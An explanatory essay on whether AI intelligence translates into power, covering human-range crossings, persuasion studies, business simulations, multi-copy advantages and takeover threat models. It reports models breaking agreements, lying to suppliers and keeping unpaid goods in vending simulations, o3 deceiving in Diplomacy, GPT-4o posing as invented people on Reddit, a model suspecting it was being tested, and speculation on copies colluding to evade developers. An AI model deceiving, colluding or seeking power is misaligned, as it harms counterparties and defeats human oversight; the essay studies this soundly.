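Such a ratio is meaningful only if zero on the scale means none of the thing being measured. The figure for body temperature differs between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Modern IQ has the same problem. If psychologists had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same two people would differ by a factor of nearly four.

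Stephenson accepted Wechsler's method for physical traits but doubted the results for mental ones. On an intelligence test for applicants to University College London, the people at the same two ranks scored 50 and 400. He pointed out that a longer test or a broader group of people would widen the gap.

Wechsler and AI Impacts could both be right, because small differences in several abilities can multiply into large differences in achievement. Suppose a scientist's output is the product of five unrelated abilities, and people at the top of the range have 2.5 times as much of each as people at the bottom. If the logarithm of each ability follows a bell curve, the top-to-bottom ratio for output is 2.5^√5, or about 8. If the same people were at the top or bottom in all five, it would be 2.5⁵, or about 98.

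### Broken rocket cars

In games, machines took decades to cross the range of human ability, longer than one would expect if that range were narrow. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that chess programs needed about 49 years to get from a beginner's level to beating every human. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the figure for Go at over 30 years. AI Impacts (2020) also gives over 30 years for draughts, and about 20 for getting from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft.

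AI crossed the human range much faster at sorting photographs into categories. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) reports that programs passed untrained people in 2012 and a trained person in 2015. But hardly anyone competes at this task, and the "trained" standard came from one volunteer who had practised on a few hundred images, so a champion might have stayed ahead for longer.

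Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains how nearly identical brains can perform very differently. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some can drive at hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. If a slow car just has a broken fuel tank, a mechanic can fix it in an afternoon, because it already contains almost the whole design of a fast car. Someone building a car from scratch who has reached two miles per hour still has nearly all of the design work to do.

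Harmful mutations could make some brains work worse than others of the same design, as broken parts do with cars. New mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in intelligence even if a better brain were very hard to design. The similarity of human brains is therefore poor evidence that AI will move quickly from the level of a dull person to that of a brilliant one.

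Grace's argument weakens Yudkowsky's case that AI will pass quickly through the human range, but it helps his side answer the objection that geniuses rarely become rulers. If clever people mostly have fewer faults in the same design, their careers can show how much it helps to have fewer faults but not how much a better design would help.

In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander considers another explanation, that brains may be bad at chess because they never evolved for it. A powerful gaming computer would likewise be a poor calculator if it could only run Minecraft and the calculator had to be built out of blocks. If this is right, machines should take a long time to cross the human range in chess but not in tasks that suit the brain. Alexander's counterexample is driving, where he thought computers had been stuck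 for a while between the worst and the best humans. Computers have since improved, though it took them most of a decade. Waymo's analysis of its driverless trips through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers.

Alexander ends up taking seriously the idea that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among humans are large. If so, he would expect AI to take a long time to cross the human range in "political acumen", as it did in chess. But he also worries that if evolution made humans that much more intelligent in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

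### Language models and the human range

In 2025 someone wrote on X that the idea of a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism." He added that AI had crossed it in less than 7% of the field's 75-year history, or about five years, and had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. He also noted that he had won a bet on the subject, having given AI a better chance than the researcher Paul Christiano did of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

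Readers then disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded, since the original diagram has no units. He confirmed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from one level to the other, but he did not withdraw his claim that intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's. A former colleague remembered him making a much stronger prediction, that AI would go from being almost useless for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months.

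Some defenders of the diagram treat language models as a special case. These models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote, which quickly brings them to roughly the writers' level but may help them less in going further. A different kind of AI might still move quickly through the human range. But progress doesn't seem to have slowed when models reached that level, at least as measured by the length of the software tasks they can complete. The defence also makes the diagram very hard to test, because anyone can explain a slow crossing by saying the AI was the wrong kind.

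AI crossed the human range faster in mathematics than in chess, going from grade-school problems to the field's most famous open problem in about five years. In 2021 OpenAI's best system solved only a little over half of a set of grade-school word problems. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Ten months later an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and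 Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Alexander once described a "hard takeoff" as an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. The real crossing took about 60 times as long, though only a tenth as long as the crossing in chess. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, but that has not given it anything like the power to build a ring around the sun.

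### Does power keep rising above the human range?

If Yudkowsky is right that people differ very little in intelligence, that could explain why intelligence and power are only weakly related among humans. When racing cars have almost identical engines, the drivers decide who wins, and the results suggest that engine power hardly matters. We couldn't predict from those results whether a car with ten times the power would beat all the others or leave the track at the first bend.

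A narrow human range therefore makes the human record less informative, but it isn't evidence that power keeps rising with intelligence. How much an advantage helps depends on the task. Top sprinters all take roughly 0.15 seconds to react to the starting gun, and a machine could react thousands of times faster. That would gain it at most 0.15 seconds in a race, but a trading firm with the same advantage in a stock market could take every good price before anyone else reacted. Determining whether politics is more like the sprint or the stock market requires evidence from politics itself.

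### Humans and chimpanzees

The human record has no case where one side was far more intelligent and ended up in control, but the comparison between species seems to offer one. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, disputes this reading in *Better without AI*. He writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that made a big difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution, in which people pass on and improve what earlier generations knew. The Industrial Revolution then made people vastly more powerful, almost certainly without any change in their inborn intelligence. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) also gives culture as much credit as biology.

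Chapman puts the change too late. Before anyone farmed, people had spread to every continent except Antarctica and had probably helped wipe out many of the largest animals. But they did it with spears, fire and sewn clothing, which no single person invented, so culture could still be most of the explanation.

Culture also needs brains that can support it. Human brains are about three times as heavy as those of chimpanzees, which have had just as long to build up a culture but have built very little. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues reported that two-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but were much better at learning from others. The intelligence that gave humans control may have been largely an ability to learn from each other.

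If so, a brilliant AI working alone has weaker prospects than the species comparison suggests. But AI doesn't start from nothing, because developers train it on much of what people have written. Humans still have their culture, so they are in a better position against AI than chimpanzees were against humans.

Vinding similarly argues that chimpanzees can hardly understand human politics or science, while humans have concepts, such as those of physics and computing, that would let them understand any future intelligence to some extent. This offers limited reassurance, because a programmer can know exactly how a chess program works and still lose to it every time.

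There is also only one species like ours. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* discusses what happens between other animals that differ in intelligence. Examples in which the cleverer animal isn't in charge are easy to think of. Leopards kill chimpanzees, and ravens haven't displaced eagles.

A reader of Grace's essay suggested that general intelligence may not be useful until it is close to the human level. Grace replied that animals would then have either a lot of it or none, as with flight, but they seem to have every level in between. Both could be partly right, because a little more intelligence may help any animal find food but give it control over other species only once it can accumulate knowledge across generations.

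### People and nations

Garett Jones, the economist Patel cites, makes a related argument about groups in *Hive Mind* (2015). He estimates that one extra IQ point goes with about 1% more pay for a person, while one extra point in a country's average IQ goes with about 6% more income per head. Over 15 points, that comes to 16% more for the person and about 140% more for the country. He suggests that people with higher scores save and cooperate more, which also benefits their neighbours.

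Even if Jones were wrong about this, scores would correlate more strongly with income for countries than for individuals, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out in an average over millions of people. Comparing 1% with 6% avoids this problem because it compares the sizes of the effects. But it doesn't show whether higher scores make countries richer, since rich countries also have better schools, food and medicine, all of which raise test scores.

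The national scores are also unreliable. Many studies have used figures from Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who in 2002 had no test results for more than half of their 185 countries and filled the gaps with averages from nearby ones. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from developmentally disabled children in Spain. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African tests and found an average more than ten points higher than Lynn and Vanhanen's. International school tests provide better data, and higher scores on them also go with faster economic growth, but the same doubt about cause remains. Capable people plausibly make each other more productive, but the 6% figure deserves little weight.

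### Can one line rank every mind?

Yudkowsky's diagram puts a mouse, a chimpanzee and a person on one line, with room for AI further along. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no such line exists. To draw one, somebody would have to list every type of task, weight each one and combine the results into a score. Different but equally reasonable weights could rank the same minds differently. For instance, many AI systems would rank much lower if seeing and grasping objects counted as much as solving verbal puzzles.

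Even on a single measure, how far apart minds appear depends on how the gap is calculated. Slate Star Codex compares animals by encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size. Mice have about 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger than the gap between mice and chimpanzees if we subtract (5 against 2), but smaller if we divide (a factor of three against five).

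Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case is weaker for humans than for AI. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that people have several separate intelligences. Most researchers in the field disagree, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. AI's abilities are much more uneven. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people." People who worry about AI takeover have noticed this too. A reference page on the forum LessWrong, *relative ability*, advises against the term "human-equivalent" because it wrongly suggests that an AI's abilities are balanced like a human's.

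The takeover argument can work even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. An AI that was better than people at every task would come out ahead however the tasks were weighted. For a takeover, it would be enough for the AI to be better at whatever brings power. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to go on outperforming machines at some things for as long as the two have different architectures. That would protect people a great deal if those things included winning allies and judging whom to trust, but little if they were just folding laundry and catching balls.

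## How well AI systems do at persuading, dealing and running businesses

Researchers can directly test AI systems on some of the skills that helped people gain power, such as persuading others, making money and bargaining. They have learned most about written persuasion, where AI now beats skilled humans when it has someone's full attention.

### Persuading people who are listening

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid people to discuss one of ten British policy questions by text with a stranger, either human or AI, who was trying to change their mind. The researchers didn't tell participants which it was. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The table compares the results with those of a control group that chatted with an AI about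 something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard, since they chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

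The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. This suggests the AI won by supplying more arguments rather than by reading people better. Saying 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, so the advantage may be smaller in face-to-face conversations.

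Another of the experiments measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, so the AI's effect was just over three times as large. The ratio between total donations was smaller, because people in the control group also gave something. The canvassers' figure is imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to ordinary donations.

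Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

AI can also talk people into choices that are bad for them. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot promoting the worse fund cut the share who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as effective when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers paid to promote a fund had less influence. Madoff's clients trusted him because their friends did, but these participants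 had no such reason to trust the chatbot.

### Persuading people who have other things to do

Participants in these experiments had agreed to sit through the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up.
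- The second used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. (In standard deviations, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36, which makes the open conversation about 11 times as effective rather than 21.) The covert chatbot could argue only after people mentioned the policy, and most people presumably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. The result therefore shows that a persuader who can't choose the subject may get few chances to argue, but not that hidden arguments fail when people read them.

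Political campaigns have the same difficulty. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds very few signs of AI persuasion outside experiments. One campaign before the American elections of November 2026 had a chatbot text voters, and only 1.7% of them replied. At that rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies. Even if everyone who replied were as easy to persuade as the people in the open conversation, only about 360 would change their minds. If the effect faded as it did in Hackenburg's experiments, about 50 of them would still hold the new view some months later.

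Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in those elections and did worse than the polls had predicted. That is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and advertisements can't respond to people as chatbots can. Successful covert persuasion would also be hard to detect.

Linch recounts a covert experiment in which researchers in Zurich posted comments by OpenAI's GPT-4o on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI's accounts did better than about 98% of human users. In some comments, the AI posed as invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The forum's readers had asked for arguments, so the AI didn't have to win their attention, but the experiment shows how persuasive it can be when nothing stops it from lying.

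Linch guesses that, overall, AI is somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion, broadly defined. His definition includes building relationships and founding ideologies, which a 14-minute chat can't measure. His estimate looks too low for the narrower skill of winning an argument by text.

### What the persuader gains

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that AI can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those prices, a campaign with $10 million could persuade about 133,000 to 208,000 voters instead of 100,000. The difference could decide a close election, but a rival with about twice the budget could match it using traditional methods.

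Any votes an AI won would go to a candidate rather than to the AI. Someone who changes their mind about a policy after talking to a chatbot has no obligation to it and won't necessarily act on its next request. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the power may instead go to organizations that can afford the best systems, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

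An AI seeking power for itself would gain more by persuading a few people who control something it needs, as Rasputin did with the empress, than by persuading the public. Its average effect on the public is therefore a poor guide to whether it could do this. An AI that persuades only one of 100 bank employees may still gain access to the bank, unless one of the other 99 reports it first.

### Running a business

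Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has built a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. Complications include suppliers who act against the model's interests, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The table gives average final balances from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

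| Model | Developer | Balance after one simulated year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

These are large gains on $500, and a big improvement on early 2025. *Vending-Bench* (2025) reports that every model failed in some runs of the original test, forgetting orders, misreading delivery dates or getting stuck in irrelevant "meltdown" loops from which it rarely recovered. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* estimates that a good strategy would make about $63,000, still roughly four times the best model's result.

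Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models now available, ranked only 12th in November 2026 on a test of running a vending machine for a year. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It also suspected throughout that it was being tested, and recalled details from the paper about the test. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and a customer's complaint as an exam question. Its score may therefore understate how well it would run a shop it believed was real, but being unable to tell real trouble from a trick is a serious weakness in a manager of any business.

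In 2025, Anthropic had a version of Claude, called Claudius, run a shop selling snacks and other goods in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in this first phase the shop lost money, Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and better tools made the second phase profitable, but that people could still manipulate the system and it had trouble staying within the law. It was ready to agree a price in advance for a large quantity of onions until an employee pointed out that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

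Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is harder than running an office shop, which has customers nearby, because AI systems have to think of a business, launch it and find buyers among the public. The ventures on its page include Santa Picked Up, with four sales and a loss of $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, with two sales and a loss of $503. Several others have sold nothing. Many human start-ups also lose money at first, so these results don't show that the businesses will fail. But the systems, like the campaign chatbots, seem to have trouble attracting people, even though they can serve customers who do come.

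### Bargains and betrayals

Andon Labs also runs contests in which several models operate competing vending machines and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and soon sold below it. According to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, lied to suppliers and won with $11,182. Andon Labs lists the same figure as Opus 5's average when it runs a machine alone, so the result doesn't show that cheating its competitors made the model richer.

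In September's contest, the models didn't collude, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four games, kept goods it hadn't paid for.

Betrayal can be good business in a game that ends on a known date. Suppose two sellers each earn $100 a week while they keep to an agreed price. One who undercuts the other earns $180 for a single week, and after that both earn $60. If *δ* is the chance that trading continues for another week, keeping the agreement is worth more when

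100/(1 − *δ*) > 180 + 60*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

This holds when *δ* is above two thirds, meaning the sellers expect to go on trading for more than three weeks. In the last week of the simulated year, *δ* is zero and cheating is always more profitable. Real businesses seldom know their last week in advance, and a supplier they cheat can sue them or warn others. A human who built a coalition the way Opus 5 ran its vending machine would probably run out of allies. Stalin betrayed his allies one after another, but each alliance lasted long enough for him to remove a rival.

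AI systems have also bargained on behalf of people, as when Claude agents traded goods for Anthropic's staff in *project deal* (2026). One agent, whose owner had let it buy itself a present for under $5, offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, and the seller's agent expressed delight that they would go to "a fellow Claude". An agent that treats the other side as kin may not get its owner the best price, and trading with such a friendly counterpart is poor practice for dealing with a hostile stranger.

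The board game Diplomacy tests alliances more directly, because seven players negotiate in private and no promise is binding. In 2022 Meta's system Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues later found that Cicero won mainly through good tactics and was worse than people at deceiving and persuading. When the media company Every had language models play each other in 2025, OpenAI's o3 did especially well by deceiving the others. In one game it lured Claude Opus 4 away from an ally by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow, and then eliminated Opus 4. A year later, Claude Opus 5 itself broke agreements in the vending-machine test. The two settings differ, but a developer's models can evidently become much less trusting, or less trustworthy, within a few releases.

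### Does training on coding help with any of this?

Patel doubts that training AI on tasks such as coding has much to do with power. The vending results give some support to this, since Fable 5.2 ranked so low. Opus 5.5 also made less than the older Opus 5, but that difference could be chance. Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5's average.

Evidence on persuasion supports him too. Simon describes a study of 19 models and more than 42,000 people in Britain, in which larger models were more persuasive, but extra training for persuasion made a bigger difference. If persuasiveness came with general ability, such training should have added little. The finding is hardly reassuring, though, because a developer who wanted a more persuasive model could probably make one.

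Over a longer period, the evidence points the other way. In less than two years, while developers concentrated on coding and similar work, their models went from losing track of orders to making thousands of dollars in a simulated year. They also became more persuasive. Linch cites a pooled analysis of earlier studies that found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models now outperform standard campaign advertisements, based on experiments with 19,145 people. As among people, these skills tend to rise together, but the system that is best at one is often not best at another.

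We can't tell whether coding practice caused the improvement, because developers changed many other things at the same time. A cleaner test would be to train only one of two copies of a model heavily on coding, then have both bargain with the same people. For now, Patel's claim looks too strong for running a shop, where planning and keeping track of details matter a lot. It is more plausible for getting strangers to trust you with authority, which these trials barely tested.

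### What nobody has tested

None of these tests required a system to keep allies for years, as Stalin did in the 1920s. The vending simulation covers one year, and the covert persuasion experiment lasted eight weeks.

Nobody in the tests had to risk anything serious for the AI. Giving away 21 pence is a much smaller risk than joining a coup. Cortés kept a following after losing most of his Spaniards in one night, but no experiment shows whether people would stay with an AI after a disaster, or obey it when someone else was threatening them.

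A version of Project Vend in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom in late 2025 came closest to testing an AI against determined rivals. Reporters talked Claudius into giving away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5. Anthropic had added a second AI as chief executive to impose some discipline, but a reporter produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the chief executive's powers, and both systems eventually accepted them. Newer models might well detect the forgery, and Fable 5.2 would probably have suspected it at once. But the reporters were only playing, and a real rival could also have bribed the supplier, gone to court or unplugged the machine.

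## Advantages an AI could have that no human contender had

Most of the systems in those tests worked alone or in small groups, as people do. But a developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and none of them needs sleep. Even an AI no more skilled than a capable human would differ in these ways from every human who has sought power.

### 440 working years in four days

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a list of advantages that Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, expected digital minds to have. A computer can copy a program quickly and exactly, while every human starts life knowing nothing that their parents learned. Brains tire after a few hours and decay after a few decades. A microprocessor's parts also work about ten million times as fast as neurons. Copies could even swap memories as data files, so that a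 billion of them might all know whatever any one had learned in the past hour. (Bostrom adds that this would require them to store memories in the same format.)

In September 2026 OpenAI ran many copies of its AI to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The AI agents proved that an initially smooth flow, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year.

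An agent-hour isn't equivalent to a mathematician's hour, though. Many agents may pursue the same bad idea, while a person with a good one can save years of work. OpenAI's staff also managed the agents. They gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents over from other problems, and used another AI tool to pass the best insights between groups. So the agents mostly shared knowledge by exchanging text, as people do, rather than by merging memories.

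In the Navier–Stokes work, the agents wrote about 40 times as fast as most people type. They used about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 100,000 words per agent-hour. The work was also cheap for its scale. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026) calculates that all the problems OpenAI attempted that week would have cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes part would have cost $6.5 million, or about $7 per agent-hour.

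Copying helps most when many workers can try different things at once. If a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in a fixed order, *n* workers can finish it at most

1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

times as fast as one. When *s* is a tenth, 10,000 workers are only about ten times as fast as one. Mathematics suits copying well, because agents can test many approaches in parallel and a computer can check the result. Much of politics has to wait for other people. Stalin needed years to remove his rivals, and thinking faster would not have brought the next party congress forward.

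Copies would be well suited to other parts of politics. Stalin had to keep track of officials and their quarrels himself, but an AI could assign a copy to each official. It could also talk to every follower separately, in whatever terms that person found convincing, which no orator can do.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could overpower humanity through numbers alone. He assumes that they have roughly human abilities and can do anything a person working remotely could do. His estimate rests on the fact that developing a model takes far more computing than running it:

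1. Training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. The computing that trained it could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.
4. It could equally run 300 million copies for one year each.

Three hundred million copies would be over 1,000 times as many workers as Google has, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones. Karnofsky chose his assumptions for an AI arriving around 2036, and the estimate is very sensitive to them. If running a copy took ten times as much computing, there would be only 30 million.

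Karnofsky sets aside why AI systems would turn on people, and makes the very large assumption that they would coordinate to do it. Three hundred million humans who secretly agreed to overthrow every government might well succeed too. For people, most of the difficulty is in reaching such an agreement and trusting the others to keep it, so Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on whether AI systems would find this easier.

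### Would copies stay loyal to each other?

Bostrom thinks a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, which he calls a "copy clan", might avoid the conflicts of purpose that make human groups inefficient. An able human deputy may betray a ruler because he wants to rule, but a copy that wanted exactly what the original wanted would gain nothing by replacing it.

Whether copies of an AI would cooperate depends on their goal. If every copy wants the same forest planted, they have no reason to fight. If each wants to keep *itself* running, they become rivals as soon as computing power is scarce, even though their programs are identical.

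Copies also have to keep the same goal despite different instructions, experiences and retraining. The Claude agents that traded goods for Anthropic's staff, for instance, bargained on behalf of different owners. Even copies that kept the same goal could disagree about how to achieve it if they had seen different evidence. A copy planning a revolt would also need to know that its partner was a loyal copy, because a developer could send fake invitations to join a plot and see which copies accepted.

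Copies would also tend to make the same choice in the same situation, which changes the odds of keeping a secret. If each of 100 employees in a criminal firm has an independent 2% chance of informing in a given year, the chance that nobody informs is 13%. If the employees were copies that always chose alike, that chance would be 98%, but in the other 2% of cases all 100 would inform.

So far, models have mostly not conspired in this way. Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that researchers did not see "very significant scheming or collusion" in models, so developers could use them to monitor each other. He called this perhaps the most important good news about AI safety. He also warned that if models began to scheme, the scheming would be hard to measure, because they already understand much about their own situation.

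### Rare talents in one system

Only one person in 3.7 million is more than two standard deviations above average in four unrelated abilities. An AI developer would have to produce that combination only once, because every copy of the trained system would have it.

This doesn't make such a system easy to produce. In the discussion of *The bullseye framework*, an essay arguing against AI doom, one commenter points out that the abilities needed to take control of humanity overlap heavily with those needed to run a multinational company, which people will want AI to do. Another replies that an AI would have to be close to the best at all of them to conquer the world, which is very unlikely because hardly any human comes close. But developers probably will aim for this combination of abilities, and the rarity of such humans is weak evidence about what training can produce. Current models' abilities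 are still very uneven, however.

A single system with many talents also has less of an advantage over an organization than over a person, because companies already combine rare talents by hiring different people, such as a good engineer and a good negotiator. An AI would still save much of the time that those people spend explaining things to each other.

Bostrom also listed six abilities that would be especially useful for taking over the world, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to his book. He calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. An AI might start with one or two of the six and use them to develop others. For instance, an AI that was very good at AI research might build its own social skills.

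The guide also quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether it might instead resemble the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Elephants have much larger brains than mice but don't rule over mice.

### Is long-term planning worth much?

Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that a powerful AI with long-term goals could exist, but doubt that it would defeat people. They discuss each of Bostrom's six abilities.

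| Ability | What Bostrom thinks it is for | Barak and Edelman's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Improving AI | Raising its own intelligence | Hardware may limit what better software can achieve |
| Strategy | Reaching distant goals despite opposition | The world is too unpredictable for elaborate plans |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control and winning support | Intelligence has diminishing returns here |
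| Hacking | Stealing money and hardware | This is a specialist's skill, not a leader's |
| Technology research | Building weapons and surveillance | The same |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover | The same |

Barak and Edelman's main argument is about strategy, which resembles weather forecasting. Suppose a forecast's error doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is 1,000 times its original size. That takes about ten days. Measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately would add only ten more days. Barak and Edelman think companies and countries behave similarly, because so many unpredictable people affect each other, and that beyond some point even a brilliant planner does no better than someone with a few sensible rules.

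They also expect long-term planning to be hard to train. A bridge design can be stress-tested before the bridge is built, but a ten-year strategy takes ten years to produce its result. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a learner gets through 100 steps 37% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. A program learning chess can go back and try again, but nobody can do that when running a country.

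Vanessa Kosoy replies in the comments on Barak and Edelman's essay that wealth and technology, unlike the weather, have kept growing for a long time, so early advantages need not be lost in random variation. Barak answers that simple rules already capture the predictable part of such trends. Simple rules may be enough to forecast growth, but an AI could benefit from growth without forecasting anything. If its resources grew just 1% a week faster than those of a rival that started with the same amount, it would have about 13 times as much as the rival after five years.

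Another commenter argues that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would use short plans in areas where it does have an advantage, such as breaking into computers and running copies of itself there. Barak told Kosoy that hacking is a well-defined task, since anyone can check whether an attack works. People could therefore use AI tools without long-term goals to find and fix the same weaknesses, though it is harder to say whether they would fix them in time.

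Barak and Edelman's scepticism about social manipulation is less convincing. They point out how hard it is to talk a dog into giving up a bone, but a commenter notes that people are much better than other dogs at getting the bone, because they can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. The experiments in which AI out-argued champion debaters also suggest that human ability isn't the upper limit of persuasion.

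### Two firms

Humans competing with an AI would have AI tools of their own. Barak and Edelman compare a firm run by a human chief executive, with AI engineers and advisers, to a firm made up entirely of AI. Both can design products and write software equally well, so the all-AI firm's only advantage is whatever an AI adds as chief executive. That advantage may be small if long-term strategy offers little scope for brilliance.

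The human chief executive can also ask an AI adviser for its reasons. The adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss and explain that this will increase market share, which the company can then measure. An AI chief executive might instead have a strategy like a chess program's queen sacrifice, which makes sense only after working through a huge number of possible replies. The board would have to follow such a strategy for years without understanding it, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would agree to that.

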